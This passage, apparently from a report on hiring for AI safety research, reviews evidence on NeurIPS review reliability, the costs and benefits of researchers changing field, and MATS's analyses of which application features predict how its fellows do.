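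Many of the disagreements concerned borderline papers. When the organisers later showed committee members the other committee's reviews, 48 per cent of the answers said the paper could have gone either way. In other cases, experts differed about the value of the work, or one committee noticed a serious fault that the other had missed. There may also be no single correct ranking of papers. Co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

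Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of a review score is personal opinion. They divided each score into three parts:

- the quality of the paper as all reviewers would see it
- how generous the reviewer is in general
- the reviewer's own opinion of that particular paper

Once reviewers' general generosity was removed, shared judgement had a variance of 1.28 and the rest of the score had a variance of 1.27. Shared judgement therefore made up almost exactly half of the variation. The model implies that two reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.50, and the two committees' average scores in 2014 correlated at 0.55.

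Acceptance is still informative. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49 per cent chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15 per cent for a paper that it rejected. As a rough illustration, suppose each paper by a strong researcher has a 50 per cent chance of acceptance and each paper by a weaker researcher has a 15 per cent chance. If each submits one paper, the strong researcher is about three times as likely to be accepted. If each submits three and the decisions are independent, the strong researcher is about 37 times as likely to have all three accepted. Three acceptances out of three are therefore much less likely to be luck than a single acceptance.

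A CV lists acceptances but leaves out rejections. The weaker researcher in this example has an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one paper accepted after submitting ten, and someone who sends the same weak paper to four conferences in turn has nearly a 50 per cent chance of success. Three acceptances in three attempts look the same on a CV as three in twenty, so an interviewer might ask what else the applicant submitted. The decisions also may not be independent, since three papers written with the same famous supervisor on the same popular subject may all have been accepted for the same reason.

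A promising student with one rejection and no acceptances may have been unlucky. Cortes and Lawrence warn against using counts of top conference papers to judge individual researchers. They consider the counts especially unreliable for people early in their careers and for reviews that cover a short period. Both conditions apply to many applicants to fellowships and junior safety posts.

### Review scores and later influence

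Averaging over many papers reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct a fault that most reviewers share. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted the papers with the most references, but their choices would be no good. So Cortes and Lawrence checked whether the papers that reviewers liked in 2014 had become influential seven years later. They measured influence by each paper's citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result.

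Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence also found 680 of the rejected papers online, 427 of which had appeared in other publications. Among the rejected papers, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers had been fairly good at spotting weak papers and poor at picking the best ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

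Range restriction probably explains part of why the correlation for accepted papers is only 0.05. The committees chose papers largely by their scores, so the accepted ones fall in a narrow range of high scores, where the correlation will be weaker than it is across all submissions. The low figure suggests that an employer would gain little by finding out whether an applicant's accepted paper had scored a seven or an eight, but it doesn't mean that acceptance is unrelated to influence.

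Citations are also a poor measure of what a safety employer wants to know. They reflect attention from other researchers, which a paper may attract because its method is easy to reuse. A valuable test for deception might interest only a few dozen people when it is published.

### Growing conferences and AI-written papers

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS review decisions were less consistent in 2021 than in 2014, although submissions had risen from 1,678 to 9,122. The experiments up to 2021 therefore don't support researchers' common complaint that peer review has become more arbitrary as conferences have grown. Growth in submissions alone is not enough reason to discount a recent paper.

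Growth could still weaken the signal if a conference responded by accepting a smaller share of papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that selection became more arbitrary as the standard rose. In 2021, the two committees recommended 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for special presentations, and only three papers were on both lists. Some of this disagreement arose because committees also considered how many people a talk would interest. Even so, an award or a featured talk may not be a more reliable sign of talent than an ordinary acceptance.

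Both experiments took place before language models could write a plausible conference paper or review, so their results don't directly apply to papers from 2025 or 2026. AI might change what an acceptance means in several ways, most obviously by making papers less work to produce. A researcher who once had time for two submissions a year may now manage six, and, as the example of the ten weak papers shows, more submissions lead to more acceptances even if the work is no better. If conferences accept a fixed share of submissions, this will mostly benefit people who submit more than their competitors.

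AI also makes it harder to tell what a paper's first author did, since an agent may have written the code and run the experiments. The paper alone doesn't show whether the author noticed the agent's mistakes or was lucky that there weren't any.

If the 2021 NeurIPS experiment were repeated today, reviewers on both committees might ask the same AI model for an opinion. Their scores might then agree more closely than they did in 2021, making the process look more reliable. But the committees would be sharing one model's preferences, and authors could learn to write for them. Repeating the experiment would therefore not be enough to show whether acceptance still picks out good work.

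An employer can interpret a publication record more reliably by questioning the applicant closely about their papers, or by giving them a short problem related to a paper and comparing their answer with it. Both tests are harder for applicants whose best work is several years old than for those who have just finished a project, so they may favour recent graduates, whose publication records are otherwise the hardest to interpret.

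## What happens when researchers change field

Even if an applicant's publication record clearly owes little to luck, it was earned on another subject, so a safety employer has to guess how much of the applicant's ability will carry over to safety research. Studies of other sciences seem to give conflicting evidence. Researchers tend to do less influential work when they leave their subject, but outsiders sometimes solve problems that specialists couldn't.

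### The pivot penalty

In *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to study what happens when people move away from their earlier work. For papers, they measured the size of the move by comparing the journals a researcher cited in a new paper with those they had cited before. Scores ran from zero, for citing the same journals in the same proportions, to one, for citing none of the earlier journals. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. This penalty appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades.

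Researchers who change subject may already have been struggling, which would produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore also looked at events that pushed researchers out of a subject or drew them into a new one, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They found a penalty there too, so earlier struggles can't be the whole explanation. Expertise, reputation and professional contacts tend to belong to the old field, and the evidence suggested that this accounts for some of the loss.

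These losses matter differently to an employer because a lack of expertise may make a newcomer's research worse, while a lack of reputation may only mean that fewer people notice it. A well-known safety team can share its reputation and contacts with a new member. The measure also describes only the move itself. Once someone has written several papers on a new subject, the next one no longer counts as much of a departure, so an employer can infer little from the penalty about how good that person will be after five years.

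### Changing subject before a PhD

People early in their careers have less expertise and reputation to lose by changing field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 applications for PhD places at a large public research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent of them, the applicant's latest degree was in a different subject from the PhD. The study measured the distance between two subjects using published estimates of how much the text of their research abstracts differed.

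Applicants who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades. After allowing for grades, test scores, the rank of their university and other differences, a change of average distance still lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points. This effect is small compared with the university's overall admission rate of 15 per cent. An undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale would reduce an applicant's chance by about the same amount.

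A referee who had published in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty. This result wasn't statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, but it was on two others. Such a referee can confirm that the applicant has already done some work in the field, as a safety researcher can for someone leaving mainstream machine learning.

Students who had changed subject by the average distance were about 11 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time after enrolling than otherwise similar students who hadn't changed subject. But Xiang and colleagues found no significant link between distance and the number of papers students published or how often other researchers cited them. They also found no reliable evidence that students who moved further were more likely to be among the top fifth of their cohort.

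If the university had been unfairly strict with people changing subject, those it admitted should have done better than their classmates. They apparently didn't, although this is a weak test, because it compares averages and any unfairness might affect only borderline applicants. The publication result is encouraging for employers, since newcomers who pass a demanding selection process may do as well as specialists. But PhD students have years to catch up, while many safety organisations want a new researcher to contribute within weeks.

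Repeated changes of field may mean something different from one deliberate move into safety. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* reports that the most productive scientists changed topic less often than others in the first twelve years of their careers, but more often later. One suggested reason for the early difference is that some young scientists keep switching because they find an area dull or too hard to make progress in.

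### When outsiders do better

Other studies have found that outsiders do unusually well. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to areas of the life sciences after an eminent researcher died early. A working-paper version, which covered 452 such deaths, found that the researcher's collaborators published far less in the area afterwards, while papers by other scientists increased by 8.6 per cent on average. These additional papers drew on a different body of research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. According to a summary of the working paper, NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), outsiders often used ideas from other domains to tackle mainstream questions in the area.

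An outsider in this study is anyone who hadn't collaborated with the eminent researcher, so some may have worked on related topics for years. But the additional papers were also more likely to come from people who hadn't been active in the field. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that intellectual, social and resource barriers keep outsiders away, and that they enter only where the researchers already there are less hostile to ideas from elsewhere. Their successes therefore come from the fields that were most open to them.

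Jeppesen and Lakhani (2010), in *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 contests in which companies published scientific problems from their own laboratories for anyone to solve. The contests involved more than 12,000 scientists, and the judges didn't know whose solutions they were reading. Scientists were more likely to win when a problem was further from their own field. Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest this is because people at the margins bring different perspectives and rules of thumb.

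These findings can all be true because the studies observe different people. A scientist in a contest can choose to work only on a problem that resembles one they have already solved. *Distance Dilemma in Innovation Crowdsourcing*, a conference abstract, adds that distance can also discourage people from taking part. The few distant scientists who enter may therefore have a particularly good idea. Hill and colleagues included people who changed field for many different reasons, and many of them presumably had no such idea.

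Companies may also publish the problems their own specialists couldn't solve, which would make a fresh approach more valuable than usual. A company that runs a contest needs only one good answer, but an employer has to pay and supervise everyone it hires, so it needs to care more about how a typical newcomer will do. Hiring people mainly for a small chance of brilliance makes sense only where one breakthrough would be worth many failures.

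Blind judging helps outsiders too. An unknown scientist with the best solution can win a contest but may struggle to get a paper noticed. An employer can get some of the same benefit by reading an applicant's work before looking at who wrote it.

Outsiders who succeed often keep their old tools. A physicist who studies cells with methods from physics may still cite physics journals, and the measure used by Hill and colleagues would then count the move as shorter than the change of subject suggests. That physicist is better placed than one who abandons physics to compete directly with biologists.

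### How far a machine learning researcher has to move

A researcher might spend five years training language models and then move to experiments on overseeing them, which means checking the models' work when people can't easily judge it. The two subjects share much of their software, many of their methods and the same leading conferences. The move is probably short when measured by the journals or wording of the papers, so these studies suggest the penalty would be small.

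A move into oversight research may be much longer in the choice of problem, since researchers there can't always judge their progress by a rising score. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this difference, which neither measure of distance captures. A move into theoretical alignment research would be long in both respects.

Hill and colleagues also measured impact largely by citations, which are a poor guide to what safety employers value. The pivot penalty is therefore a reason to expect newcomers to start slowly, but it doesn't measure how much they will reduce the risks their employer cares about.

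The contests suggest a useful interview question. An employer can describe a problem its team is stuck on and ask what the applicant would bring to it from their old field. An applicant who can offer only general talent is more like the average researcher in the study by Hill and colleagues than like a contest winner.

### What MATS found about its applicants

MATS has come closest to testing these questions on people entering AI safety. Its May 2026 overview covers 31 analyses of how it selects fellows, using data on five cohorts (MATS, 2026). The overview is unsigned, reads like an internal working document and has not been peer reviewed. Some of its written conclusions conflict with its tables, which are more reliable.

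About 2,200 people applied for the tenth MATS cohort, in summer 2026. A language model screened them and scored their applications, about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, and MATS made about 120 offers. The mentors' rankings show which applicants they wanted. Mentors in earlier cohorts also rated fellows during the fellowship, and those ratings are some evidence of how well the fellows worked.

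MATS built its own pivot penalty into its applicant scores. Research skill made up half of the score for empirical projects, but MATS reduced the research skill component by 15 per cent if an applicant's experience was only adjacent to the mentor's subject and by 40 per cent if it was distant. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* found that other reductions hardly improved predictions of whom mentors would rank. But it tested only reductions of 30 to 60 per cent for distant experience, so it doesn't show that MATS needed to penalise distance at all.

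Of the 480 applicants in that analysis, 65 were ranked by at least one mentor. Relevant research skill was the best predictor of being ranked, followed by mathematics. The score for machine learning engineering did not improve the prediction, but mentors may still have valued engineers, because the score may have overlapped with others or measured engineering badly. According to MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, mathematics mattered most to interpretability mentors, while software engineering and soft skills mattered most to those working on control and oversight.

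### Referees and later ratings

MATS also recorded where applicants' referees worked, which gives a rough idea of where the applicants had worked or studied. Its *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants to the tenth cohort, and its *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the ninth. Mentors rated these fellows on a scale of roughly one to ten. Each rating is an average across skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety and mission alignment.

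| Applicant has a referee from | Ranked by a mentor: with such a referee | Ranked: without one | Mean rating: with such a referee | Mean rating: without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI safety organisation | 19.6% | 7.2% | 7.65 | 7.31 |
| A university, in AI or machine learning | 11.3% | 7.1% | 7.18 | 7.67 |
| The AI or machine learning industry | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.19 | 7.52 |

Applicants with a safety referee were nearly three times as likely to be ranked as those without one. Fellows with referees from mainstream machine learning, whether in academia or industry, later received slightly lower ratings than other fellows. These results appear to support employers who prefer safety references and distrust mainstream success.

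It is weak support, though. All the differences in ratings are less than half a point, and MATS gives no margin of error for them. Only 21 of the 86 fellows had a referee from industry. Range restriction could also have produced the pattern if applicants without a well-known machine learning referee needed other strengths to get in. Having a safety referee did not improve MATS's predictions of mentors' ratings once it had its reviewers' scores, although this test included only 59 fellows. The referee may have drawn attention to qualities that the reviewers could already see.

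### Degrees, papers and later work

MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tested several parts of the application together. For the seventh cohort, these were a programming test, the applicant's highest degree and how many technical topics they knew at each of three levels. For the next two cohorts, MATS added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on safety.

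The table shows how much of the variation in mentors' ratings these features accounted for. With so few fellows, even random numbers would appear to explain some of the variation, so the last column gives the amount expected by chance, assuming five features in the seventh cohort and nine in the others.

| Cohort | Fellows | Variation explained | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% | 9% |
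| 8 | 67 | 34% | 14% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% | 17% |

The seventh cohort's result is no better than chance. The other two are somewhat better, but MATS tested its predictions only on the fellows whose data it had used to make them. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts. So degrees and papers may have helped a little, but a mentor who had only the application would still have been wrong about many fellows.

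Later publications were easier to predict. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* used much the same features to separate fellows who went on to publish from those who didn't. When one fellow from each group was picked at random, the one who published had the higher score 72 to 78 per cent of the time, depending on the cohort, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the reviewers' score for publication record contributed most to the prediction.

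This is the nearest thing to public evidence that an applicant's earlier papers predict research after a safety fellowship, but they predict only whether a fellow will publish more, not whether the work will be better. The groups were also small. The eighth cohort's analysis included 21 fellows, 10 of whom had published. Only 13 of the 87 fellows in the ninth cohort had published by the time of the analysis, since they had finished about six months earlier. For both cohorts, plausible success rates ranged from under 60 per cent to nearly 90 per cent or more, and the rates would probably be lower if tested on new fellows.

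Technical tests didn't clearly do better. Scores on CodeSignal, a standard programming test, predicted who got into MATS but didn't predict mentors' ratings in any of the three cohorts. MATS's *Part A — Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between application scores and results on a separate work test, designed by Anthropic, among the 87 applicants who took it. All 87 had already passed several stages of selection, which would make a real relationship harder to see.

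Applicants to MATS took a short test of research taste, in which they assessed an imaginary research direction. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47 per cent of applicants with the top grade but only 12 per cent of those with the bottom grade. Test scores barely correlated with application scores, so the test may have measured something that a CV doesn't reveal. But mentors could take the test result into account when choosing, and MATS can't yet compare it with how the fellows did.

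### What counts as doing well

MATS's measures of success are also only weakly correlated with one another. Reviewers graded a research plan that each fellow wrote during the programme. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between these grades and mentors' ratings fell from 0.23 in the seventh cohort to 0.06 in the ninth. The grades had almost no correlation with later publication. If grades, ratings and publication are barely related, an applicant's record can't predict all three well.

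Mentors' ratings of the four qualities were mostly positively correlated, perhaps because a mentor who liked a fellow's work rated everything highly. A growing number of mentors reportedly care mainly about how well fellows carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. The ratings may therefore be a fair guide to who will make a good contributor, but a poor guide to who could choose which problems a team works on.

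Everyone with a rating had also passed a very selective process. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 but 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. The results therefore can't show how the many rejected applicants with good machine learning papers would have done.

There appears to be no comparable public analysis from the training programme ARENA, LASR Labs in London, the field's funders or SPAR, which runs part-time remote research projects. Anthropic reports how many of its fellows it hires, but not whether those with PhDs or papers are more likely to be hired. In an earlier MATS survey, from 2024, 20 per cent of the 72 former fellows who replied had a PhD and 68 per cent had published alignment research during or since the programme, most commonly as a post on the forum LessWrong. The published results also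 don't show whether those with PhDs were more likely to have published.
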